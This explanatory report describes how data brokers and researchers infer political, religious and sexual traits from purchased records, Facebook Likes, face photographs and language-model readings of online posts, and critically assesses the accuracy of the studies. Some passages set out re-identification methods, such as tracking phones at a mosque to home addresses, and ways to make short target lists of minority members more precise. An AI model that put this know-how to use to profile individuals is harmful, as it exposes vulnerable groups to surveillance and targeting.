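# Inferring political beliefs and identity from commercially available personal data

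## What is sold about people and how a belief is inferred from it

Companies, researchers and governments can estimate a person's politics, religion or sexuality from records in which the person never mentions any of them. They use digital traces, the records people leave by using a device or service, such as location points, purchases, posts and Facebook Likes. Many collect no traces themselves and instead buy them in a market that mainly serves advertising but also supplies insurers, private investigators, police forces and intelligence agencies.

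### Who sells what, and to whom

A data broker is a company that sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. A firm that buys a supermarket's loyalty-card records and resells them is a broker, but a supermarket that studies its own customers is not. California law uses almost the same definition, adding that the company must act "knowingly", and requires brokers to register with the state every year. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues used a 2025 register of 522 firms in *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026). By May 2026, about 570 firms were registered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026).

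In December 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine data brokers to explain their business, and it published its findings in May 2014. None of the nine collected data directly from consumers. They got most of it from other brokers, and seven of the nine traded with each other, so anyone trying to find out how a company got a particular fact would have to trace it through a series of resellers. The study's figures are old, but the supply chain appears similar today. Lecher (2026), in *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them*, lists public records, commercial databases and other brokers as the sources.

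Brokers sell several kinds of personal data. Consumer files describe what a household buys, owns, earns and subscribes to. Those of Acxiom, a large Arkansas broker, hold predictions in more than 3,000 categories, according to The Markup's *Who’s buying your personal data* (2026). Public records supply property deeds, court cases, hunting licences and voter registrations, which in some states include the voter's party. At least 22 states prohibited commercial or non-election use of voter records when the FTC looked, so party registration cannot lawfully be sold to every buyer. Location points come from phone apps and from the systems that place advertisements in them. About 110 of California's brokers admit to gathering precise location, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026). Browsing records come from cookies, small files that let advertising networks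 follow a browser from site to site. Some firms also copy public social media posts in bulk. PeekYou, one of the nine brokers the FTC studied, built profiles of individuals from more than sixty social media sites, news sources and blog platforms.

A buyer who does not want individual files can buy an audience segment, a list of people or devices under a shared label. The Markup's *From heavy purchasers of pregnancy tests to the depression prone* (2023) describes a file from Microsoft's advertising platform Xandr with 650,000 rows, each with the name of a segment and the company that supplied it. The segments that the FTC listed in 2014 included "Leans Left" and "Bible Lifestyle".

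Insurers, lenders, non-profits, estate agents, investigators and governments all buy from brokers, and the price can be small. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a week of data on visits to a Planned Parenthood clinic that sold for $160. According to *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, a page from the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, California now makes brokers disclose whether they have shared data with law enforcement, foreign actors or developers of generative AI. *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, counts 32 brokers that sell to AI developers. The table in *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), from the privacy campaign group EPIC, shows that the social media monitoring firm Brandwatch reported selling to or sharing with the federal government, state governments,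 law enforcement and AI developers. EPIC took the table from the brokers' own filings, and seven of the 33 firms in it later said that their entries were wrong, so the register is a shaky guide to who buys.

American intelligence agencies call this material commercially available information, meaning data about people that anyone, or any approved customer including a government agency, can buy. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), a memo from the office that oversees the agencies, included data that companies provide exclusively for government use. The ODNI (2022) report, written by outside advisers, covered only data that the general public can buy. It also left out stolen data and anything that an agency gets by warrant or subpoena. The 2024 memo set stricter handling rules for data about sensitive traits, among them political opinions,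 religious beliefs and sexual orientation.

### Recorded, stated and inferred

Data in a broker's file can be recorded, stated or inferred. Recorded data includes an entry in a voter file, in a state with party registration, showing that a person registered as a Republican on a certain date. Stated data is what people report about themselves, such as by ticking "conservative" on a marketing survey. Inferred data is a guess about a person made from other data. In the FTC's example, a broker sees that someone has a boating licence and concludes that they like boating.

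That guess is nearly always right, so it is a slightly misleading example of the category. A broker that labels someone left-leaning because of a magazine subscription and a postcode is making the same kind of guess from much weaker evidence. Recorded data such as party registration can also mislead, because some people register with a party only to vote in its primary.

Buyers may not be able to tell actual data from derived data. The brokers in the FTC study sold both in the same catalogues, where "Political Affiliation" and "Religious Affiliation" were listed next to "Height" and "Vehicle Ownership". A label like "Political Affiliation" could come from a voter roll or from a model. Even entries that look like plain facts can be guesses. One file that Lecher describes gave six different ages for the same person. The 2024 ODNI memo told agencies to assess whether the data they buy reflects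 "underlying biases or inferences", but this is hard to do when the seller bought the data from another seller.

### Why ordinary records carry information about beliefs

People who share political or religious beliefs tend to live near each other, have friends in common, go to the same places and like some of the same things, so a record of where someone lives or goes, or what they like, is weak evidence of their beliefs. An analyst can use this link without knowing why it exists.

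An invented example shows how the evidence adds up. Suppose two parties have equal support in a county, and 30% of one party's supporters subscribe to a hunting magazine, compared with 10% of the other's. Among 100 supporters of each party, there are 40 subscribers, 30 of whom back the first party. A subscription therefore raises the estimated chance that a person backs the first party from 50% to 75%, or from even odds to three to one. If the person also drives a pickup truck, and trucks are twice as common among the first party's supporters as among the other's, the odds double to six to one, or 86%.

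The second step assumes that the truck and the magazine are independent pieces of evidence. If both mostly reflect living in the countryside, the truck adds little to the evidence from the magazine, and 86% is too high. A good statistical model allows for this overlap. Links between tastes and parties also become outdated, and a taste that distinguishes one party's voters in Ohio may not do so in Oregon.

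Brokers can also draw inferences from where someone lives, without data from a phone. The Census Bureau publishes ethnicity, age, income and education for particular city blocks, and the FTC found brokers using this data. It also found that they sold segments for individuals, households and whole postcodes. An inference listed under one person's name may therefore describe their neighbours.

### Three routes from data to a guess

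The simplest way to infer a belief is to apply a direct rule. An analyst draws an outline around a mosque, pulls every phone that appears inside it early on Friday afternoon, and flags the phones that return in, for example, three weeks out of four. The records contain no name, but they do contain an advertising ID, the identifier a phone gives to apps and advertisers. The place where the phone spends its nights is usually a home address, and a property record or consumer file can supply the name that goes with it. Linking a nameless record to a named person in this way is called re-identification. ODNI's advisers gave an example that takes even less work, in which a buyer could use phone location or advertising records to identify everyone who attended a protest.

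Rules take little effort to make, and anyone can read them and see what they do. But a rule that infers religion from mosque visits also flags the caretaker, and perhaps the man who runs the shop next door, since phone positions are not exact. Until somebody checks the flags against people whose religion they already know, the rule is plausible but its error rate is unknown.

A trained model infers a characteristic from examples of people known to have it. The FTC described the method using camping gear. A broker picks out people who bought some in the last year, works out which characteristics they share, and then searches its database for others who share them. For politics, the starting group could be voters whose party registration is on file. The modeller feeds in everything else known about them, uses software to find the weights that best separate one party from the other, and tests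 the result on people held back from the training data. The result is a score for each person, often from 0 to 100, and someone still has to choose the score above which a person counts as a member of a party.

A model's accuracy depends a lot on who was in the starting group. People who register with a party or announce their politics online are probably more partisan than those who do neither, and so easier to tell apart. A model can be accurate on such people in testing but less accurate on the quiet majority that a buyer wants to know about.

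A large language model, which has learned from very large amounts of text, can guess a person's beliefs without first being given examples from people whose beliefs are known. An operator can paste in a person's posts and ask which party the writer probably supports, then ask about religion or guns. Scott (2026) argues in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* that AI frees a government from the limits of human sorting, so it could draw such conclusions about gun ownership, religion, associations and political leanings from billions of purchased data points. Scott works for EPIC, and the argument is a forecast. The ease of asking doesn't make the guesses accurate, and it makes it tempting to skip checking them against known cases, a routine step when a model is trained for the task.

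### How often the guess is right

Researchers usually report accuracy as an AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen member of the group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. It measures how well the model ranks people, regardless of how many members there are to find.

A buyer, however, usually wants to know what share of the people the model flags really have the trait. That share is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population with the trait. The F1 score, which also runs from 0 to 1, is the harmonic mean (twice the product, divided by the sum) of the positive predictive value and the share of people with the trait whom the model finds. A model that does badly on either one therefore gets a low F1 score.

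Take a model that finds 90% of a group and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, and run it on 100,000 people. If the base rate is 1%, there are 1,000 members, and the model flags 900 of them. There are also 99,000 non-members, and it flags 9,900 of those. The list has 10,800 names on it and 900 are right, which is 8.3%. The same model gives very different lists as the group grows:

| Base rate | Members | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | F1 score |
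|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% | 0.90 |

In every row the model classifies 90,000 of the 100,000 people correctly, so a seller could truthfully advertise "90% accurate" for all three. In the top row, a model that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate. The AUC is also the same in every row, about 0.965 if the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width. That is an excellent result, but eleven in twelve of the people flagged in the top row are not members.

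When two large parties have similar support and the buyer ignores people who back neither, each party's supporters make up about half of the people being classified. A mediocre model that finds 70% of a party's supporters and wrongly flags 30% of the rest is then right about 70% of the people it flags. With the same error rates, a model looking for a religious or sexual minority that makes up 1% of the population is right about only 2.3% of the people it flags. A test on equal numbers of members and non-members sets the base rate at 50%, so the share of flags that are correct in that test will not carry over to a city where the group is rare.

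A list that is 8.3% correct is eight times better than picking names at random, which may be good enough for an advertiser sending cheap leaflets. An agency that used it to question people, or a private group that used it to expose them, would target 9,900 people by mistake.

Being a small minority gives a group only limited protection, because a buyer can change the inputs. Running the first model only in a district where the group makes up 20% of residents raises the share of correct flags to 69%. A buyer can also raise the cut-off score. With the same bell curves, a cut-off that flags only one non-member in 1,000 still flags about 300 of the 1,000 members, along with 99 non-members, so three-quarters of the names are correct. It misses about 700 members, which is a problem for counting the group but hardly matters to a buyer who wants a few names.

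## Predicting politics, religion and sexuality from Facebook Likes and profile photographs

Researchers had already predicted age and gender from web-browsing logs, and sexual orientation from a person's place in a network of Facebook friends. A 2013 study of Facebook Likes brought such predictions to wide attention, and later studies made them from photographs of faces. Michal Kosinski, who worked at Cambridge in 2013 and later at Stanford's business school, is an author of the Likes study and of three of the main face studies. All four use much the same method.

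### Politics, religion and sexuality from Likes

In 2013 a Facebook user's Likes were public by default. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. The volunteers came through myPersonality, a Facebook application that Stillwell owned, and also supplied their profile details and psychological test results.

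The researchers took politics and religion from the users' own profiles. For sexuality they used the profile field "Interested in", and counted anyone interested only in their own sex as gay. They judged ethnicity by looking at 7,000 profile pictures. Every trait in the table below except ethnicity is therefore one that users had been willing to state on Facebook.

The researchers began with a table that had a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, with a 1 where the user had clicked Like and a 0 everywhere else. Only about ten million of its more than three billion cells held a 1. They compressed the table with singular-value decomposition, which finds Likes that tend to occur together and replaces the thousands of columns with a much smaller number of combined scores, called components. One component might be high for people who like country singers and hunting brands,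 for example. They kept the top 100 components, so each person was represented by 100 numbers.

For each trait they then fitted a logistic regression, which gives every component a weight, adds up a person's weighted scores and converts the total into a probability. They split the users into ten groups, fitted the model on nine and predicted the tenth, and repeated this until every user had a prediction from a model fitted without that user's data. For sexuality they used only 30 components, because they had data on the sexuality of fewer users.

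| Comparison | Rarer group's share of the sample | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 14% | 0.95 |
| Gay or straight men | 4.3% | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | 35% | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | 10% | 0.82 |
| Lesbian or straight women | 2.4% | 0.75 |

These numbers are easy to misread because the abstract gives them as the percentage of "cases" the model got right, and a case here is a pair of people, one from each group. Only 4.3% of the men were gay, so if the scores follow bell curves, a cut-off that caught 80% of the gay men would produce a list in which only about 15% of the men were gay.

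The comparisons are also narrower than "politics" and "religion" suggest. The religion test separated Christians from Muslims and left out everybody else, including people with no religion. The politics test covered 9,752 users in two groups, which the researchers call liberals and conservatives in one place and Democrats and Republicans in another. It left out people who support neither party.

The median volunteer had 68 Likes. To test how the number of Likes affects accuracy, the researchers took 500 users with at least 300 each and repeated the predictions using random draws of between 1 and 300 Likes. Predictions from even one random Like were better than guessing. Each further Like improved the prediction by less than the one before, presumably because some of its information overlapped with that of the others, as with the pickup truck and the hunting magazine in the earlier example.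 The published curve covers gender, age and a personality trait called Openness. Party and religion may well follow the same pattern, but the researchers did not plot them.

The Likes that contributed most to the predictions were rarely about the trait being predicted. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers had labelled gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, such as a campaign for same-sex marriage. Such a Like is strong evidence, but for the rest the model had to rely on weaker and much more popular Likes. "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives", for example, were both moderately good signs that a man was gay.

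Weak evidence from several Likes adds up quickly, so avoiding explicitly gay pages gives little protection. Five independent Likes, each twice as common among gay men as among straight men, would raise the probability that a man is gay from 4.3% to about 59%. The true increase is smaller because real Likes provide overlapping evidence.

Later work extended the approach to other traits. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43 between predicted and actual income. The Likes and status updates improved predictions beyond what standard demographic facts could provide, which matters to a buyer who already has those facts and is deciding whether to pay for more data.

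### Sexuality from dating photographs

Researchers can apply nearly the same procedure to photographs once face-recognition software has converted them into numbers. VGG-Face, a program trained to recognise the same celebrity in different pictures, converts a face into a list of several thousand values. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) compressed those values and used them in a logistic regression to classify users of an American dating site as gay or straight.

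According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the researchers started with 130,741 public photographs and kept 35,326, showing 14,776 white users, with equal numbers of gay and straight people. From a single photograph, the model distinguished gay from straight users with an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photographs per person, the AUC rose to 0.91 and 0.83. People who judged the same kind of photographs scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women, which is not much better than guessing.

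The Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, two American gay rights groups, called the research "junk science" in a joint statement. Some of the better critics accepted the scores but disputed the explanation. In Wang and Kosinski's sample, the average gay man's face had a narrower jaw and a longer nose than the average straight man's, and the average lesbian's had a larger jaw than the average straight woman's. They connected these differences with prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormone levels before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial shape.

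Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, both Google researchers, and Todorov, a Princeton psychologist, offered a simpler explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They argued that people choose how to look in a dating photograph, and that gay and straight people on average choose differently. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions. Straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians, and gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight men and women. Among men under 31, straight men were 75% more likely than gay men to have a beard, goatee or moustache.

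They then built a deliberately crude rule for telling a lesbian from a straight woman. It guesses that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and picks at random if both or neither do. The rule was right 63% of the time. A simple model that added six more questions, on topics such as hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, reached 70%, compared with 71% for the face software. They also thought that camera angle could account for the apparent differences in bone structure, since a picture taken from slightly below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead. This part of the argument is weaker because they inferred the angles from the visible nostrils in composite portraits rather than measuring them.

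In *Author Note*, a reply last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang answered that VGG-Face is meant to recognise a person despite changes of pose and styling, so its output should mostly reflect fixed features. They also said that the outline of the face alone gave an accuracy above 70% for men and 60% for women, that their heat maps showed the model using the face and ignoring the background, and that the model did about as well on Facebook photographs. The argument about VGG-Face is shaky. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite tests by Tom White, a New Zealand researcher, who could tell a smiling face from a neutral one 92% of the time using only VGG-Face's output. The Facebook result is also weak evidence, since people choose their Facebook pictures too.

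Two replications followed. For a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2019) collected 20,910 new photographs from dating sites, this time from many countries. The AUC from one photograph was 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women. Prediction worked again, but women were easier to classify than men, the reverse of what Wang and Kosinski had found. The outline of the face, one of the best clues in the original study, was among the worst in the new one.

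Leuner's other tests are hard to explain by any single cause. Balancing the gay and straight men for facial hair, or for glasses, left the score for men almost unchanged at 0.67. Head angle correlated only weakly with sexuality, at 0.16 or less. When three people posed once in a stereotypically gay style and once in a stereotypically straight style, the models gave both pictures of each person the same label, although six pictures are weak evidence. These results count against grooming and camera angle as the only explanation. But Leuner also shrank each photograph to a grid of 25 coloured squares, which removes every facial feature, and a model still scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women. A model that used only the measured shape of the face did no better, at 0.62 and 0.72.

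Another problem with the design is that the straight photographs all came from one site, while most of the gay ones came from two other sites that served only gay men or only lesbians. If the sites process pictures differently, or their users light them differently, the model could have partly learned to tell websites apart. The result with 25 squares is what one would expect in that case.

Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, went further in removing the face and found that a thin border of background around each picture was enough to classify sexuality better than chance. Three numbers, the brightness of red, green and blue in the whole image, were also enough. Gay men uploaded brighter pictures on average. This is hard to reconcile with Kosinski and Wang's heat maps, although a model may mostly use the face when it is available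 and still be able to use the background when it is not.

Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. They are right about the prediction, since photographs that people choose for dating sites do carry information about sexuality. But neither study supports the hormonal explanation, and together they show that a good part of the signal can come from outside the face. Kosinski and Wang also say that the cause matters little for privacy, because people make many grooming choices without thinking and could not easily undo them. That is a fair point about people with public dating profiles. But the cause matters a great deal for photographs taken by someone else, such as passport pictures, because they lack most of the presentation found in dating photographs.

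### Politics from faces, with and without the grooming

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, applied the method to politics with a much larger sample of 1,085,795 people, made up of American, Canadian and British users of a dating site and American Facebook users. The AUC was 0.72 for the American dating profiles, 0.71 for the Canadian, 0.70 for the British and 0.73 for Facebook. A model fitted on one of these groups still averaged 0.68 on the others. Kosinski took the human score of 0.55 from an earlier review of many studies; nobody judged these photographs. A 100-question personality test scored 0.66.

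Age, sex and ethnicity all predict votes in the United States, so the model might have been detecting only those traits. Kosinski therefore compared only pairs of people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, and the AUC fell by about 0.035 on average, to between 0.65 and 0.71. Demographic cues helped, but most of the model's predictive power came from other information.

It is less clear what the model was detecting. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and to look surprised more often. Yet head angle, expression, glasses and facial hair together gave an AUC of only 0.59, compared with 0.73 for the full model. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), Kosinski rejected comparisons with physiognomy, the old pseudo-science of reading character from the face. He said the work concerned facial images, which include self-presentation, image quality and other things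 that are not biological. Critics of the 2018 study had made a similar point.

Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, found one such cue in official portraits of about 3,300 candidates in Danish local elections. They cropped the portraits to the face and made them black and white, since red and blue are party colours in Denmark. Heat maps then showed that the model was classifying men partly by their shirt collars. The researchers cropped the men's portraits again and reported 61% accuracy for each sex, where chance would give 50%.

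In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) made the most careful attempt to remove the effects of self-presentation. They photographed people at an American private university and used 591 of them. The median age was 22, and most were liberal. Participants wore the same black T-shirt, removed their jewellery, shaved, wiped off make-up until a fresh wipe came up clean, and pulled back their hair. They looked straight at the camera with a neutral face.

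After the researchers removed the effects of age, sex and ethnicity, the correlation between predicted and reported politics was 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The prediction therefore accounts for about 5% (0.22 squared) of the variation in political scores. The researchers treat the 2021 study's AUC of 0.72 as equal to a correlation of 0.38, and by the same conversion 0.22 equals an AUC of about 0.63. Their training sample was much smaller than the million faces used in 2021, which may explain some of the drop, rather than the missing make-up and beards.

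Their abstract says that people did as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21, but that figure comes from averaging 11 raters, which was possible for only 145 of the faces. When one person rated each neutral photograph, the correlation was 0.02, no better than chance. With 12 raters it was 0.16, and with 13 it was 0.02, on 59 faces. The researchers attribute the decline to the shrinking number of faces, which is reasonable, but the same noise affects the peak.

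To see whether the link went beyond students, the researchers applied the model to official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians. The correlation was 0.13 overall and 0.08 in Britain. They also found that liberals had slightly smaller lower faces, though this feature alone predicted politics with a correlation of only 0.11. The result is some evidence that stable facial features carry a little political information. It is not conclusive, because the model relied partly on the eyebrows, which people can pluck, and preparing the photographs could not reverse that. The result also applies only to politics. None of these studies tested a model for sexuality on photographs as controlled as those used for politics, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point to studies in which people judging sexuality did no better than chance once researchers had standardized the pictures.

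### What the scores allow a buyer to conclude

The Likes study supports the general claim that a model can rank people by politics or sexuality well above chance, given enough records of their tastes and a large group whose traits are known. Buyers can't infer from it that a broker's labels are accurate, because they can't tell whether the broker had data or training examples of that quality. They also couldn't easily repeat the study, since Kosinski and Wang say that Facebook stopped displaying Likes publicly within weeks of its publication in 2013. Kosinski and colleagues suggest in the 2013 paper that purchases, searches and browsing histories would work similarly, which is plausible, but they tested only Likes.

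According to Leuner's summary, Gelman and colleagues objected that a classifier like the one in the 2018 face study is of little use on the general population because gay people are a minority, and said that it ought to have a third answer for "unsure". Kosinski and Wang replied with an example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photographs of each. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, as are 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten.

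So a long list would be mostly wrong, as the critics say, but a short one could be alarmingly accurate, as Kosinski and Wang say. The short list is only that accurate if the classifier's AUC is high, however. Leuner's AUC was 0.68 with one photograph of each man. A rough calculation from that figure, assuming normally distributed scores, gives about 17 gay men in the top 100, compared with seven in a random 100.

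Everyone in these samples was also open about their sexuality, at least on a dating site. If much of the signal comes from how people present themselves to attract partners, it may be weaker or missing in people who hide their sexuality. A hostile buyer would be most interested in those people, and no study here measured accuracy for them. A high score means only that the picture resembles those that openly gay people choose to post.

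Kosinski's 2021 study left out about half of the dating site's users, who had described themselves as centrist, libertarian, undecided or something else. Its Facebook sample was stricter still, including only people whose profile and two questionnaire answers all indicated the same political orientation. If a buyer ran the dating-site model on everyone and it labelled half of the omitted users conservative, only about 35% of the people it labelled conservative would call themselves conservative, compared with 27% of the site's users overall. A campaign choosing whom to show an advertisement might still find that small gain useful, if using the model is cheap and legal. It may not be legal in the EU, which now bans some biometric sorting of this kind.

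Photographs taken by governments or employers are closer to the standardized portraits that Kosinski and colleagues took in the laboratory than to dating profile photographs. Kosinski and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation of 0.22 cannot conclusively determine anyone's political views. A buyer could use such a score to estimate which of two large groups leans further left, if both resemble the students in the sample, but it would be a poor basis for recording any one person's politics.

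## Language models that guess political alignment from ordinary online posts

The Facebook Likes model needed tens of thousands of volunteers whose traits the researchers already knew, and its only input was a table of clicks. A large language model can guess a person's traits directly from their posts. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave several models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best results were 85% accuracy on the first guess and 95% within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. According to a survey, *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the test covered 520 profiles and eight attributes, which did not include politics. People had labelled the profiles by hand, so the score partly measures how often a model agreed with a human reader.

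*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people reveal their party when they write about subjects other than politics.

### Debaters and partisan forum users

Users of Debate.org argued in pairs for and against a proposition. Lee and colleagues took the site's debates from 2007 to 2018 and kept the 3,511 users who had named a party, 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats. Each debate had a category, such as politics, religion, science or music, and the researchers called all nonpolitical debates "general".

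Reddit profiles have no field for a party, so the researchers inferred it from the forums, called subreddits, where people commented. They labelled 1,000 people from r/Conservative as Republicans and 1,000 from r/democrats as Democrats, leaving out anyone whose comments there had a negative average score (upvotes minus downvotes). They collected up to 100 recent comments by each person from across the site, discarded those from the two source subreddits, and joined the rest into one text per subreddit. After cleaning, 1,992 users remained.

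The researchers tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model that people can run on their own computers. Each model read one text at a time and returned "Republican" or "Democratic" with a confidence from 1 to 5. Neither was given any of the users' labels to learn from. To classify a person, the researchers kept only the texts with the model's highest confidence rating for that person and took the majority label among them. On average, this left 2.4 of a Reddit user's 21 general-topic texts.

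Lee and colleagues report F1 scores, worked out for each party and averaged. With two groups of equal size, random guessing scores 0.5, and the score is usually close to the plain share of correct guesses. On single texts of all kinds, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. Those are poor results, but the model's confidence was informative. GPT-4o's least confident guesses were no better than chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. That is why the verdicts on people are so much better than the guesses about single texts:

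| What the guess was based on | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One general text, best conventional classifier | 0.612 | 0.579 |
| One general text, GPT-4o | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| A user's general texts, GPT-4o | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A user's political texts, GPT-4o | 0.750 | 0.829 |

The researchers trained conventional classifiers, such as logistic regression, on four-fifths of the labelled texts and tested them on the rest. On single general texts from Debate.org, GPT-4o's lead over the best classifier was not statistically significant. The table makes GPT-4o's lead in classifying users look larger than it was, because the researchers did not run the classifiers under the conditions that produced its scores of 0.685 and 0.799. When both were tested on the same data, GPT-4o scored 0.649 on Debate.org users and 0.689 on Reddit users, against roughly 0.6 for the best classifier on each site.

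Even that comparison favours GPT-4o a little. The researchers weighted GPT-4o's guesses by confidence but combined the classifiers' guesses by simple majority vote, saying that the classifiers produce no confidence scores. Logistic regression does produce a probability, which they could have used instead. When GPT-4o also used a simple majority vote, its lead on Reddit users fell from 0.07 to about 0.02.

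GPT-4o was not much more accurate than the older classifiers. Nor was it clearly better than the Likes model, whose AUC of 0.85 for party corresponds to about 77% correct on two equal groups, if the scores follow bell curves. But GPT-4o matched or beat the classifiers without any users labelled with their party, which the older models required.

### How general the general text was

Some subjects revealed political alignment much more than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from a user's religion texts alone, nearly as high as from their politics texts. It scored 0.698 from science and 0.687 from health, and lower from sports, music, fashion and films. The ranking was similar for both models, and fairly similar on the two sites. A subject tended to be more revealing if its language resembled political language, or if many of the people who discussed it also discussed politics.

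GPT-4o was most confident about texts with words such as "tax", "abortion" and "climate", but also "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", and least confident about texts with words such as "foods" or "space". Both parties used some of the revealing words, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", about equally often, so the model was probably using what people said about these subjects, which a simple word count would miss.

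Some of the material labeled "general" is political by any ordinary standard, such as a health text that argues about abortion. For Reddit, the researchers had GPT-4o sort subreddits into categories by their descriptions. It put r/climateskeptics under science, r/MarchAgainstNazis under society and r/Jordan_Peterson_Memes under funny, so comments from all three counted as non-political.

Lee and colleagues tested whether political text in the general categories explained their results. They trained a separate classifier to recognise such text, removed whatever it flagged, and repeated the test on the half of the data they had held back. GPT-4o's score for Debate.org users was 0.670, hardly lower than before. For Reddit users it fell from 0.799 to 0.722, so some of the original result probably came from political talk in forums with non-political labels. Some political text may also have survived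 the filter, since the classifier was mediocre at recognising it on Reddit, with an F1 of 0.673. Even so, leftover political comments probably don't explain the whole gap between 0.5 and 0.722.

### Which people the scores describe

The models had to choose between two parties, and the test had about equal numbers of users from each. It included no moderates, independents or non-voters. The Reddit users were also regulars in a partisan forum whose other members liked, or at least tolerated, their comments. Such users are likely to show their politics even in forums about unrelated subjects, such as cars.

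The indirect labels are a smaller worry. To check them, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two forums and guessed which side each came from. They were right 85% of the time individually and 92% by majority vote. This confirms that comments in r/Conservative sound conservative, but not that the people who wrote them are Republicans. A libertarian who votes for neither party could easily have ended up in the sample.

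Leaving out people who support neither party matters here, as leaving out centrists did in Kosinski's 2021 face study. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 300 are Republicans, 300 are Democrats and 400 support neither party, and that the model is right about 80% of the partisans, as it was on Reddit. It also has to label the other 400 as Republican or Democrat. If it splits them evenly, it labels 500 people Republican, of whom only 240, or 48%, are Republicans.

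A model might not split the 400 unaligned people evenly between the parties. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write profiles of people described only by a name or a demographic group. Given a name, all four usually described the person as liberal and seldom as neutral. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, described the person as liberal for 999 of 1,000 men's and women's names. Writing a profile is a different task from judging someone's posts, but the result suggests that a model may default to liberal when the posts give little evidence. If it labeled four in five of the unaligned people Democrats, only 39% of its Democratic labels would be right, compared with 63% of its Republican ones.

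A buyer could avoid much of this by ignoring low-confidence guesses or allowing "neither" as an answer, but Lee and colleagues did not test how well that works on people who support neither party.

In other ways the test understates how well the method works. The researchers excluded political posts to make the task hard, whereas a buyer would use everything. They also used at most 100 comments per person, and many people have written thousands. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Even Llama, the weaker of the two in most tests, scored 0.745 on the filtered Reddit texts, above GPT-4o. A user can also run Llama without any company seeing what it is used for.

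The models' training data may also have included some of the posts used to test them. The Debate.org collection, which lists users' parties, has been on a public website for years, and Reddit is a common source of training text. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate what the models inferred from what they had learned in training.

### Usernames, advertisements and demographic facts

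Lee and colleagues collected the posts themselves. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) instead gave web-browsing models only usernames on X, formerly Twitter, and had them look up everything else. The researchers created 48 fake accounts with invented political views, but X suspended 21 of them. On the remaining 27, three models choosing between liberal and conservative were right about half the time, as expected by chance.

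The researchers' other sample was more realistic, with 1,384 people who had given their usernames and political views in a 2018 survey. GPT-4o classified 59% of them correctly and o3, another OpenAI model, 42%. The options were liberal, moderate and conservative, but the researchers had merged three of the survey's five answers into "moderate", so a program that always answered "moderate" might also have done well. The 59% came from the best of six ways of asking, and the others gave between 34% and 51%. GPT-4o was significantly worse at recognising conservatives than liberals or moderates. The models also gave answers for suspended accounts, where they could see only a name and a picture, and a buyer who received only the answers could not tell which ones these were.

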